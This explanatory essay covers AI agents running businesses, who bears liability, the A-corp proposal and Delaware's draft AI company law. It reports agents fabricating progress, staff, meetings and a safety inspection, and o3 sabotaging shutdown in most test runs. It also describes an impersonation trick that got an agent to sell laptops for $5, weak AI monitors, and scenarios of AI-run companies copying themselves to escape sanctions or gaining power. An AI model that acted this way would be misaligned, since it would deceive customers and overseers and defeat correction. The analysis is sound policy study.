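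The shop's publicity also overstates Luna's position. An archived copy of Andon Market's home page calls the shop "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and includes a slogan signed "Luna, Owner". The lease, the staff and the money all come under arrangements that Andon Labs made. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post under Luna's name, gives a more useful account of who decides what. Luna approved orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and changes to the staff schedule without asking anyone, but turned to "the Board" when a checkout tool broke. That division is plausible for a shop, but the post is weak evidence because Luna wrote it and has made false statements about the shop before.

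Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses, which include a café in Stockholm, as having zero human "decision-makers". People still serve the customers and make the coffee, and the dismissal shows that people make some of the important decisions. "Zero-human company", a phrase that spread in 2026, is even less accurate for such a business because it leaves out both the staff and the company that employs them.

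HurumoAI came closer to having no human staff. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded this start-up in 2025 and filled its posts with AI agents, including the chief executive and the head of technology. In an article for *Wired* that November, he wrote that agents had reported progress and user tests that never happened. When he joked about a company trip, they exchanged more than 150 messages to plan it and used up the $30 of credit he had bought for them. After about three months, HurumoAI had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a program that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate. Ratliff had help from a human programmer.

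Online businesses don't need shop assistants, so agents have a better chance of running them alone. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and compete for real profit. The fifteen it displays include Same Day Funeral Programs, Translated by Tomorrow and Santa Picked Up. Together they had made twelve sales and lost $2,742. Ten had sold nothing, and the largest loss by any one business was $503. These numbers are too small to show which model is the best entrepreneur, and some of the businesses may improve with time. But the results do show that an agent can now launch a business cheaply without being able to find customers for it. Flor's forum, YesNoMaybe.com, earned more in a year from advertising than all fifteen had from their customers, even though its software had little or no intelligence.

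### Who signed, who paid and who could stop the agent

Someone harmed by Andon Market could fairly easily find someone to sue, because Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and is named throughout the publicity. In Project Vend, the customers knew the people who ran the experiment, and at HurumoAI, Ratliff was the founder, paid for the agents and could turn them off. The greater risk is that an agent misdirects people who ask who is responsible. When Petersson asked one of the vending agents who made sure its prices were fair, it described a nonexistent pricing and finance team of four, and gave all four members names when questioned further. A customer who wrote to the "compliance officer" would have received no reply.

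People at Andon Labs and Anthropic could stop the agents, and often did. In the clearest success, a customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a person still had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email in which an agent tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a vending business. Luna, by contrast, has its own card and no one approves its routine orders, so a similar trick might cost Andon Market money before anyone noticed.

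Such reviews work only for actions that somebody has marked as risky in advance. In August 2025 Petersson tested an agent by asking for the latest monthly safety inspection of its vending machine, knowing that no such document existed. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, made up a link to the document and a summary that gave an inspection date of 31 July and reported sound electrical wiring and no fire hazards. A landlord or an insurer might have accepted the summary and let a dangerous machine stay in use. A rule that people must approve purchases would not have helped, because no purchase was involved.

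Andon Labs also uses other AI models to monitor its agents. Some read short, overlapping stretches of messages and report anything suspicious, and a more thorough model occasionally reviews the full history. The company admits that the first group often lacks the context to tell whether a statement is true. In 2025 its staff could still read almost every exchange with a customer, which is one reason they caught so much. A chain with a thousand shops could not supervise its agents that way without losing the savings that make AI managers attractive.

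None of these arrangements needed a new rule on legal responsibility. By default, a business is responsible for what its software does, so Andon Labs would be responsible for Luna's contracts and for most harm to customers or staff. Responsibility for Project Vend would be harder to assign, because Anthropic supplied the model and the premises while Andon Labs built the system and handled the goods. Anthropic does not explain how the two companies divided the losses. The losses were too small for this to matter, but someone who fell ill from eating a recalled snack from the fridge would probably have sued both companies.

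The money for compensation would also come from the companies behind the agents. Andon Labs set aside $100,000 for Luna's budget, but the law doesn't limit claims against the company to that amount. Andon Labs could instead have formed a separate LLC for the shop, put $10,000 into it, and had it employ the staff and, if the landlord agreed, sign the lease. Luna could have done the same work, but an injured customer might have been able to collect only from the LLC.

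## The A-corp: a company form designed for AI managers

Anyone harmed by Andon Market could trace its AI manager to Andon Labs, because one company ran one agent in one shop. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical harm with many more suspects. In 2030, a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent, a future version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because its network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some agent had found routers with default passwords and logged in. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent recorded as having approved the connection.

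The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein distinguish two problems in identifying an AI. "Thin" identity ties an AI's act to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity identifies a lasting AI actor with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever produced the act. They propose to solve both problems with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run.

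### Which AI a penalty would reach

Arbel and colleagues explain thick identity with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins instead care only that one of them prospers, no matter which, Anna will confess to everything and may give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. A court would have to punish both twins to deter them.

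Copies of an AI could resemble either pair. An agent whose goal is for users to get help can leave the work to a copy, but one whose goal is to provide the help itself will compete with its copies. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This is slight evidence that the survival of copies affects how some models behave. It is harder to say where one agent ends when several companies' models work together, or when a developer replaces an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time.

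Thin identity would be enough if the human behind an agent could always prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to a Walmart employee who murders people. If the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have no legal reason to hold back, even though only the employee could easily have prevented the killings. People who use AI agents are often in Walmart's position, since checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. The comparison holds only if penalties can influence an AI as they influence an employee, which the A-corp is meant to make possible.

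### Owners, keys and tokens

An A-corp would be a legal person with the usual powers of a company. Its human owners would have to identify themselves to a registry, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the registry recorded it. A shop dealing with an A-corp would normally see only the company's number, but investigators could obtain the owners' names.

The owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages so that others can check who sent them. The manager can issue other agents tokens that grant narrower powers. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. A supplier's computer would check each token against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine, and would refuse an order above the limit.

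Any act that carries a valid signature would count as the company's own. An ordinary company may dispute whether an employee had authority to make a sale, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise its agents separately from the company. This would help customers but be hard on careless companies, because a valid token shows only that a program had formal permission. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a valid token, though nobody had meant to give it that power.

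The records would also miss some of the worst conduct. A supplier can insist on a signature, but the routers in the opening story accepted a default password and would not have required a signature. Unless the agent had signed its instructions somewhere else, investigators would face the same puzzle as before.

Owners would have limited liability by default, partly to encourage people to use the form, but they would still be liable for their own wrongs, such as negligently creating a harmful system. Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if it turns out to protect owners too well.

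They do not expect voluntary use to be enough. Although a bank can refuse to deal with an anonymous agent, a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no such choice. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when dealing with the public in significant ways, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

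### Why the manager would guard its key

A signature identifies the company, but does not make the AIs inside it behave like a single actor. The argument that they would come to do so runs as follows:

1. An AI agent acts to achieve certain goals. For this it needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and a court can take them if the company harms someone.
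3. The manager that holds the key therefore has a reason to avoid harms that would cost the company more than they bring in.
4. The manager can achieve more with help. But an agent with other goals and full access could spend everything on those goals, and the manager could not sue to get the money back.
5. So the manager gives full access only to agents that it is confident share its goals. Others get narrow permissions, which it can widen as they prove reliable.
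6. Some managers will misjudge. Their companies will waste money, run out of computing power and close, which leaves the companies whose controlling agents do share goals.

The surviving company acts as one agent with coherent goals, and outsiders don't have to work out how many AIs it contains. Arbel and colleagues say an AI "wants" an outcome only in the sense that it acts in ways that tend to bring that outcome about, so none of this requires an AI to feel fear or desire.

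### Two agents and one bank account

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. The example shows how liability arises if the two agents are also given a lasting business.

Suppose an A-corp sells holidays and has $20,000 in the bank. The Istanbul agent holds the key, and its goal is to sell as many trips to Istanbul as possible. The Copenhagen agent has the same goal for Copenhagen. It also writes excellent advertisements, so the Istanbul agent would benefit from its help.

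If both agents have full access to the account, each can expect the other to spend whatever it leaves there. Both will advertise as fast as they can, and they could spend the $20,000 in an afternoon. The Istanbul agent does better by issuing a token that allows $500 of spending, on advertisements for Istanbul only. The Copenhagen agent can't promote Copenhagen at all without access to a company, so it has a reason to accept if it gets something in return, such as $50 a week for that purpose.

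Suppose a photograph for an advertisement costs $1,000 to license. Using it without permission carries a 50% chance of having to pay $4,000 in damages, an expected cost of $2,000. If the Istanbul agent alone controls the account, it buys the licence, because any damages would reduce what it could spend on Istanbul later. If both agents have full access, the Copenhagen agent may well use the photograph without paying. Doing so leaves it another $1,000 to spend on Copenhagen today, and any damages would come months later out of money it never expected to control. The same damages therefore deter infringement only when a single set of goals controls the company.

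### How stable an agent's goals are

The Istanbul agent always tries to sell trips to Istanbul, but real agents are less consistent. Arbel and colleagues themselves describe an AI's goals as a product of its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, which are all vague and often conflict. They argue that agents nevertheless adapt to costs and obstacles, for example by moving work to faster computers. They have built a website where readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond, but they report no results from it. A model that reacts to a penalty in a short exercise may also lose track of it during months of trading.

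The evidence from the AI shops is better but mixed. Claudius soon reversed its decision to end discounts, and Luna forgot its own handbook, but the best models of 2026 kept to one goal for a full simulated year.

Shared goals may also be a poor reason for a manager to trust another agent. Two copies of one model should share goals if any two agents do, but Claudius's chief executive, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius and approved most requests for leniency. A manager that shares its key only with copies of itself therefore protects the company from disloyalty but not from bad judgment.

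Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, doubts more generally that sanctions will work on AI agents. Their motives may be structured very differently from those of people or companies, so a threat to confiscate assets might not deter them. Developers and users may not want agents that give up profitable opportunities for fear of a penalty. And if agents become more capable than people, shutting them down may become impossible in practice. An A-corp reduces this last difficulty as long as the agent needs its bank account, because a court can freeze the account without finding the software.

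### How quickly bad companies would fail

The argument relies on selection to correct managers' mistakes, but Arbel and colleagues promise this only "in the long run" and do not estimate how long that is. A company with confused managers can hurt a lot of people before it runs out of money. The managers may also change faster than the courts can act. Claudius ran on three versions of Claude during 2025, and many lawsuits take longer than a year. The A-corp would still owe the damages, which is an advantage of a lasting company, but people would learn little from its closure about the models that replaced the one at fault.

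Owners can also keep a bad company alive. Andon Labs kept its boutique open at a loss because the shop was useful as research and publicity. And selection favors companies that keep their money, whether or not they obey the law. If an A-corp overcharges every customer by $5 and no customer thinks it's worth suing over, the company will outlast an honest competitor.

Selection does not protect against an AI that behaves well for years and then does something catastrophic. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would at least encourage AIs to acquire wealth openly, where the state can tax or confiscate it, and would make lawful trade more attractive than rebellion. They add that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a dangerous one. The point about open wealth is persuasive, because an AI that gathers money in secret is harder to stop. Help from other A-corps,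 though, depends on their noticing the danger in time and not being run by copies of the same AI.

### Owners who empty the account

The owner of the travel company could pay himself $18,500 in dividends and leave $1,500 in the bank. The expected loss from using the photograph without permission would then be only $750, less than the $1,000 licence fee. The company would therefore use the photograph even if the Istanbul agent had sole control. This is the judgment-proof company problem again, and better cooperation among the AIs does not solve it.

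Dividends also weaken the manager's reason to save, because the owner may take whatever the manager sets aside. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take everything and close the company. They answer that the owner of a successful A-corp may prefer to pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money on their own goals.

A salary might keep the manager motivated, but it would not protect the photographer, since an owner can pay one and still leave only $1,500 in the account. To compensate victims, Arbel and colleagues rely mainly on courts to make the owners of underfunded companies pay. Courts have rarely done this, but Arbel and colleagues want them to do it more readily for A-corps. They also expect customers to avoid companies that could not cover damages, but the photographer was never a customer and had no chance to check. A minimum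 balance or compulsory insurance would address this directly, but the article proposes neither.

### Copying as a way round sanctions

A company facing a large judgment could also move its business to a new company. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, develop this worry in a paper on what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. In their scenario, as summarised in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them.

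Nobody in an M-corp can go to prison. Suppose breaking a rule would earn a company $200,000 and carry a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $100,000, so a company that cares only about money would break the rule. A human manager facing the same sums might hesitate because they could go to prison. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, as the evidence might be spread over millions of documents of AI reasoning, some in forms that people cannot read.

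Arbel and colleagues have partial answers. Registering and funding each new A-corp would cost money, and splitting a business into thousands of companies would make it awkward to run. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. If an AI secretly copied itself to another computer, the copy would have no company or money, so it would struggle to buy computing power.

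The expense is unlikely to stop a company that would otherwise lose everything. One new company is enough to escape a judgment, and the money put into it stays with the group. The comparison with DNA may also be out of date. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites October 2026 research by Anthropic as evidence that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Arbel and colleagues say they will address the objection about criminals who switch identities, but their section on objections does not return to it.

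The registry of human owners is a better defence. US law already lets creditors recover assets that a debtor has transferred to avoid paying them. If the travel company moved its $20,000 to a sister company with the same registered owner, the photographer could find the connection and ask a court to undo the transfer. An owner could avoid this by paying a stranger to register as the new company's owner, or by forming it in a country that keeps no such registry. Hoel and Aguirre propose requiring every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it, but they admit that they have not solved either problem. For companies formed abroad, Arbel and colleagues suggest restricting access to US markets and computing power, which could work as long as the AI needs them.

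*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) presents the state's existing power to dissolve companies as an off-switch for AI-run ones. Dissolving an A-corp would end its contracts and close its accounts but would not delete the software. An AI that controlled a second company could continue its business there.

### Registering every agent

A simpler scheme would register AI agents without changing company law. Several recent proposals try to give agents the legal identity that Hadfield and Koh found missing. Hoel and Aguirre want a national registry that gives each agent a number, like a licence plate, and links it to a human supervisor. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. Software would check the agent's actions against contracts and laws as the agent worked, and could revoke the agent's authority.

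Registration provides thin identity without relying on any theory about what AIs want. It can also leave victims better off than an A-corp would, because a person who registers an agent in his own name has no limited liability. But a company is also a legal person, so he might be able to register the agent to a company with $1,500 in the bank, and victims would then lose that advantage.

Someone who must pay for any harm an agent causes can always pick a more reliable model, give the agent less money to spend, or do the job without an agent. Strict liability would encourage all three, even if no human could have foreseen the particular accident. Arbel and colleagues overlook this when they object that punishing people for harms they could not practicably have prevented deters nobody and may be unfair. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also discourage people from using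 agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

### Making the AI itself a legal person

In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that robots might one day be "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause, but European law has not followed. Brensing (2026) points out in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the EU's AI Act and the main international guidelines treat AI systems as tools under human control. In the United States, at least four states have banned legal personhood for AI, according to Markovic, but an ordinary company run by software would probably fall outside those bans.

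The case for electronic persons is that if the law could make companies into persons to help trade, it could do the same for machines to help assign responsibility. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that this might instead make responsibility harder to assign, by letting people hide behind the machine. Limited liability already tempts owners to take risks at other people's expense, and he thinks a similar shield for AI would make this worse. AIs also don't need personhood to take part in trade, since programs already make contracts for the people who use them.

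Hadfield and Koh's condition that an AI person must hold assets a court can seize would address part of Chesterman's objection, but leave the problem of copies. A court that ordered "Claude" to pay would have to decide whether it meant the model, one conversation or all seventeen copies in the householder's network. The A-corp avoids this problem because the company owes the money whichever AIs are running it. Chesterman's worry about hiding also applies to A-corps, but less strongly, because each would have a registered human owner.

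Brensing, an independent researcher who works with the AGI Rights Project, proposes an arrangement between the two. An AI would run an operating company with a limited purpose, and humans would control its holding company, which would bear ultimate liability. Victims could then also pursue the holding company, although they would gain little if it was short of money too. A pilot with European limited companies is in preparation.

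### Agents that treat the law as binding

The A-corp is designed for what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. Kolt contrasts this attitude with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "internal point of view", from which people use a rule to judge their own and others' conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. In Brensing's summary, they would design agents with a duty to refuse unlawful instructions.

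An agent that worked this way would license the photograph even with $1,500 in the bank and no chance of being caught. It might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people could not understand and might never notice. Damages would not deter such an AI, because using a loophole breaks no rule.

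Kolt calls building such agents "a tall order". An agent that behaves well only when observed can look the same as one that treats the law as binding, and AI agents often find ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Training seems to instil some restraint, though the model that kept rejecting price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations still lied to its suppliers. Even an agent that reliably tried to obey the law could misread a licence, and the company would then need $4,000 to pay the photographer.

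## Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company and Argentina's proposal

A draft bill in Delaware would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent and owned by a single owner who must keep it funded. Unlike the A-corp proposal, the bill sets a minimum amount that the company must keep in the bank. Approved owners could test such companies during a 30-month trial under state supervision.

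The plan began in 2025, when a joint resolution of Delaware's legislature told the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which businesses test something new while the state suspends some of its rules. The governor signed the resolution on 23 July (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). A subcommittee under Patrick Callahan then worked on the framework, as the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that December. Spotlight Delaware (2026) names John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, as the bill's principal drafter. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency usually tied to the dollar, and Governor Matt Meyer replied, "On it!"

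The full text of the bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that no legislator had introduced it by 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

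### What the AI manager could do

The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The owner designates an AI agent as manager, and it then runs the business and acts as the company's legal agent, so its contracts bind the company. An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do that.

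The text limits the manager's powers. Only the owner can start a lawsuit in the company's name, although Zeberkiewicz listed filing lawsuits among the things an agent might do. The owner also signs the company's filings and decides its stated purpose.

That purpose matters more than it does in an ordinary company. The certificate that creates an AIC must describe its business in reasonable detail, and the law would treat outsiders as knowing its contents. Suppose an AIC exists to sell office furniture and its manager orders $40,000 of wine. According to The Innovation Attorney, the usual rules on a legal agent's authority would apply to the manager's signature. Because of this presumed knowledge, the wine merchant could hardly claim that the manager had apparent authority. The merchant might have a claim against the owner, because an owner is liable if it allows business that it knew, or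 should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

Because software has no state of mind for a court to examine, the draft also presumes that an AI agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier who sued for fraud would therefore start with a large advantage. In the cryptocurrency case, by contrast, the Singapore court had to study what a programmer was thinking when he wrote his code.

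The rule on knowledge is very broad when a language model manages the company. If a notice about a dangerous heater was in the model's training data, an AIC that sold the heater might count as knowing of the danger even if the model never retrieved the notice. A presumption can usually be rebutted, but the draft does not specify what evidence would be enough. The presumption of intent would probably have less effect in a criminal trial, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove intent and limits how far a law can presume it.

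### An owner that need not be a person

An AIC has exactly one member. Under the company rules in the Delaware General Assembly draft, the member can be a person or a Delaware company, but not another AIC. However, only an "entity" may apply for the trial, and the definition excludes individuals, so every owner in the trial would be a company or a similar body.

This owner must fund the AIC, owes it loyalty and care, and has to keep signed records of what it does as owner. If the AIC loses its manager, the owner must run the business itself and designate a new AI agent within 30 days. The AIC dissolves if it loses its owner, which rules out Bayern's method of creating a company permanently without members.

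The draft also requires humans in some roles but gives them little responsibility. The owner must name a living person as its representative, and applicants for the trial must name an individual as their contact. The registered agent needs a human officer who is generally in the office during business hours. None of these roles carries a duty to supervise the AI or liability for the company's debts.

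A human might not control an AIC's owner either, since the text doesn't require one to. An ordinary LLC can own an AIC, and Bayern argues that an LLC's operating agreement can put a program in charge. The committee that admits applicants could reject an owner run by a program, and probably would if it noticed.

### Getting into the trial

The committee has ten voting members: the Secretary of State (who chairs it), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers, two people with experience of AI, and two others whom the Secretary of State chooses. It normally has 30 days to decide on an application, and no court can review the decision. Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions, and appeals from that court go to the Chief Justice's court. The Chief Justice could therefore vote to admit a company and later hear an appeal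 involving it, although the draft allows officials to send a designee to the committee.

Applicants must describe the risks to the public and to the businesses they will deal with, and explain how they would end the test early. They must also swear that they have the technical ability to shut down the agent, and list the state laws, regulations and licences from which they want an exemption. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection law always applies. Callahan and Allan Kyle, another member of the AI Commission, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not predict which exemptions companies would request, so it is hard to judge how much regulation the trial would suspend.

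The Delaware General Assembly draft oddly limits an AIC to testing its business with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC in the trial sell chairs to a law firm but not to an individual, and Andon Labs could not enter its boutique in the trial. This may be unintended, because the draft also requires AICs to explain where to take consumer protection complaints. If it is intended, the restriction would protect the public more than almost anything else in the bill.

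The money rules are stricter than those for an ordinary LLC. An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its line of business. It must also satisfy two conditions:

$$A > L + M \qquad\text{and}\qquad C \ge M$$

Here *A* is the company's total assets, *L* is its liabilities, including debts it may turn out to owe, *C* is its cash and similar holdings, and *M* is a minimum the Secretary of State sets. The draft gives no figure for *M*. The AIC cannot pay profits to its owner if the payment would break these conditions, so an owner could not lawfully empty the account as the travel company's owner did. The draft makes insurance optional.

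### A supplier ships $300,000 of chairs

Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and a software company owns an AIC that sells office furniture. The AIC has $60,000 in cash and no debts. Its AI manager falsely tells a manufacturer in Ohio that it has firm orders for 2,000 chairs. The manufacturer ships $300,000 worth of chairs on credit, and the manager sells them cheaply and spends most of the proceeds on advertising. When the bill comes due, the AIC has $70,000.

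The manufacturer knows whom to pursue because the AIC had to disclose the owner's name and contact details before dealing with it. The AIC also had to disclose the registration number, that the owner has a liability shield, when the test would end, and where to complain. The manufacturer can deliver its court papers to the registered agent, who must forward them to the AIC and to the owner's human representative.

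The AIC is responsible first, because the manager was its legal agent, and the law presumes that the manager intended to deceive. There should also be good evidence, because the manager must keep a signed record of everything it does and the owner must preserve the information the manager received and produced in the course of business. The preserved information is more useful than the manager's own record, because a manager that invents orders might also log them. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, recorded a meeting that never took place. The messages the manager received would show that no customer had placed the orders.

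The case goes to the Court of Chancery, because anyone who deals with an AIC after receiving the disclosures counts as having agreed to have disputes heard there. The manufacturer wins, but the AIC has only $70,000. If the AIC hasn't paid its $1,000 annual tax, the state collects it first.

Next the manufacturer tries to hold the owner liable. If someone at the software company told the manager to invent the orders, the owner is liable, because the shield does not cover an owner who "used the AIC to engage in fraud". If the manager came up with the lie on its own, it is hard to argue that the owner used the company to commit fraud. The presumptions about knowledge and intent apply to the AI and the AIC, not to the owner.

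The exception for wilful violations of the law may help the manufacturer, because the draft defines "willful" to include cases where the violator should have known that the conduct was illegal. An owner that had already heard from three other suppliers about invented orders, and had left the manager in place, would be in a weak position. The manufacturer could also sue the owner for carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent, since the draft preserves liability for an owner's own conduct. An owner that never read the manager's messages might be less exposed under the fraud exception than one that did, but more exposed to a claim of carelessness.

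If the manufacturer can't prove that the owner was at fault, it might argue that the AIC was the owner's instrument, or that the AI was acting as the owner's agent. The draft blocks both arguments if the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the lie. The AIC had $60,000, which is above the $50,000 minimum, but the definition of adequate capital also requires enough for the company's line of business. A court might well find $60,000 too little for a company that orders $300,000 of stock at once. The manufacturer could then make both arguments, but they might not succeed.

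Another provision could make all of this unnecessary. The owner must contribute more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Because the AIC now owes $300,000, its assets must exceed $350,000, but it has only $70,000. Read literally, the draft requires the owner to put in just over $280,000, which would allow the AIC to pay the manufacturer in full.

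On that reading the owner has hardly any limited liability, because every large loss creates a duty to refill the company. That is hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft, which make an AIC's debts solely its own and limit what the owner owes late claimants after a dissolution to the money the owner has received since then. It also conflicts with Zeberkiewicz's explanation that companies would join the trial to get the liability shield. A court might decide that the duty covers ordinary running costs but not a ruinous judgment. The text supports either reading. The manufacturer would recover $300,000 under the first and perhaps $70,000 under the second.

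A reimbursement clause adds to the confusion by requiring the AIC to repay its owner for most sums the owner loses in lawsuits over its role as owner. The exceptions cover breaches of the owner's duties of loyalty and care and unlawful payments of profit, but do not mention the duty to refill the company's account. If a creditor forced the owner to put in $280,000, the owner might therefore try to claim it back from the same account.

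Even the generous reading helps only if the owner has money. An applicant has to prove adequate capitalisation when it applies, but the definition of that term was written for AICs, and the draft does not require the owner to stay wealthy afterwards. If the software company had set up a subsidiary with $5,000 to own the AIC, the manufacturer might collect $75,000 in total. To collect more, it would have to persuade a court to pierce the subsidiary's corporate veil as well.

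The Secretary of State could meanwhile end the test and order the AIC dissolved. The grounds include fraud and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". But as written they cover only what the owner has done, so the Secretary might first have to show that an AI's lie counts as its owner's conduct. Ending the test would not get this supplier paid, though it would protect later ones.

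### What the public could see

Anyone could look up an AIC's certificate, which names the company and its owner and describes its business. Nearly everything that owners submit to the committee, including complaints and the results of investigations, would be exempt from the state's public-records law, and the committee's members would have to keep it confidential. If ten suppliers had already complained about the furniture company, the manufacturer in Ohio could not find out from the state.

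Callahan had promised a trial with "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. Companies may report failures more frankly if their competitors can't read the reports, which is a reason to keep technical details secret. But a supplier deciding whether to ship on credit mainly needs to know about complaints.

The public would learn the overall results from a final report, due within six months of the last test. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the state could take up to six months to start a 30-month trial, and the whole act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it. The duty to publish the report could therefore lapse before the report was due. The duty to keep records for two years after a test ends could also lapse early. Even if the act were extended, some claimants would have three years to sue a dissolved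 AIC, and its owner could lawfully delete the evidence before that period ended.

### The argument over the shield

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the law should be able to find them. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) want to "wrap AI in legal form" so that victims have a defined target and agents leave a record. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the state's industry partnership on the plan. They warn that if the United States offers no legal form for such businesses, the businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Callahan made a similar argument to the AI Commission, noting that Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use its stock trading platforms.

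The legal scholar Kevin Werbach identifies much the same gap without reference to Delaware. The abstract of his *Agents, Inc* argues that the law cannot work on AI agents unless people can identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm, tell what authority an agent had, and find money to compensate for the harm. The Delaware draft does well on identity and records but is weakest on money, because it sets no figure for the minimum and leaves the duty to refill unclear.

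James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wants safety assessments and details of industry involvement, and that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Comer argues that the AIC would help human owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica report, he also suspects that companies may be using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it adequately.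 Meyer's office said only that it was reviewing the letter.

Comer's suspicion of industry has some basis. The head of a company that hopes to build AICs co-wrote the public case for them with the official who would chair the committee, set the minimum capital and run the trial. Patibanda-Sanchez has also told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The trial would raise little, since a hundred AICs would pay $100,000 a year in tax and the state collects more than $2 billion a year from companies. Substantial revenue would come later, if the form became permanent and popular.

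The two sides compare liability under the AIC with different alternatives. An AIC has a name, a minimum balance and an owner, so a supplier is much better off with one than with an anonymous agent, but worse off than if it dealt directly with the software company, because a business is normally liable for its own software with all its assets. The software company could already get much of the AIC's protection by putting its agent in an ordinary LLC. The AIC would mainly add a rule that stops victims from arguing that the AI was acting for the owner, and in return the owner would have to meet conditions that don't apply to an LLC.

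The supporters' argument would be stronger if the draft also restricted running an LLC with software or letting an anonymous agent trade, but it forbids neither. The trial would attract companies willing to name themselves, keep records and answer to a committee, which are the least likely to disappear when something goes wrong. It could still produce useful evidence about how often AI managers cheat or fail, but that evidence would come from unusually careful owners.

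### Argentina's companies without shareholders

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out a bolder plan in the *Financial Times* on 4 June 2026, in an article to which Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, contributed. Milei proposed no regulation of AI, low taxes, and a new type of company operated by AI agents or robots. Futurism quotes him as saying that in such a company, "human shareholders may participate, but are not required".

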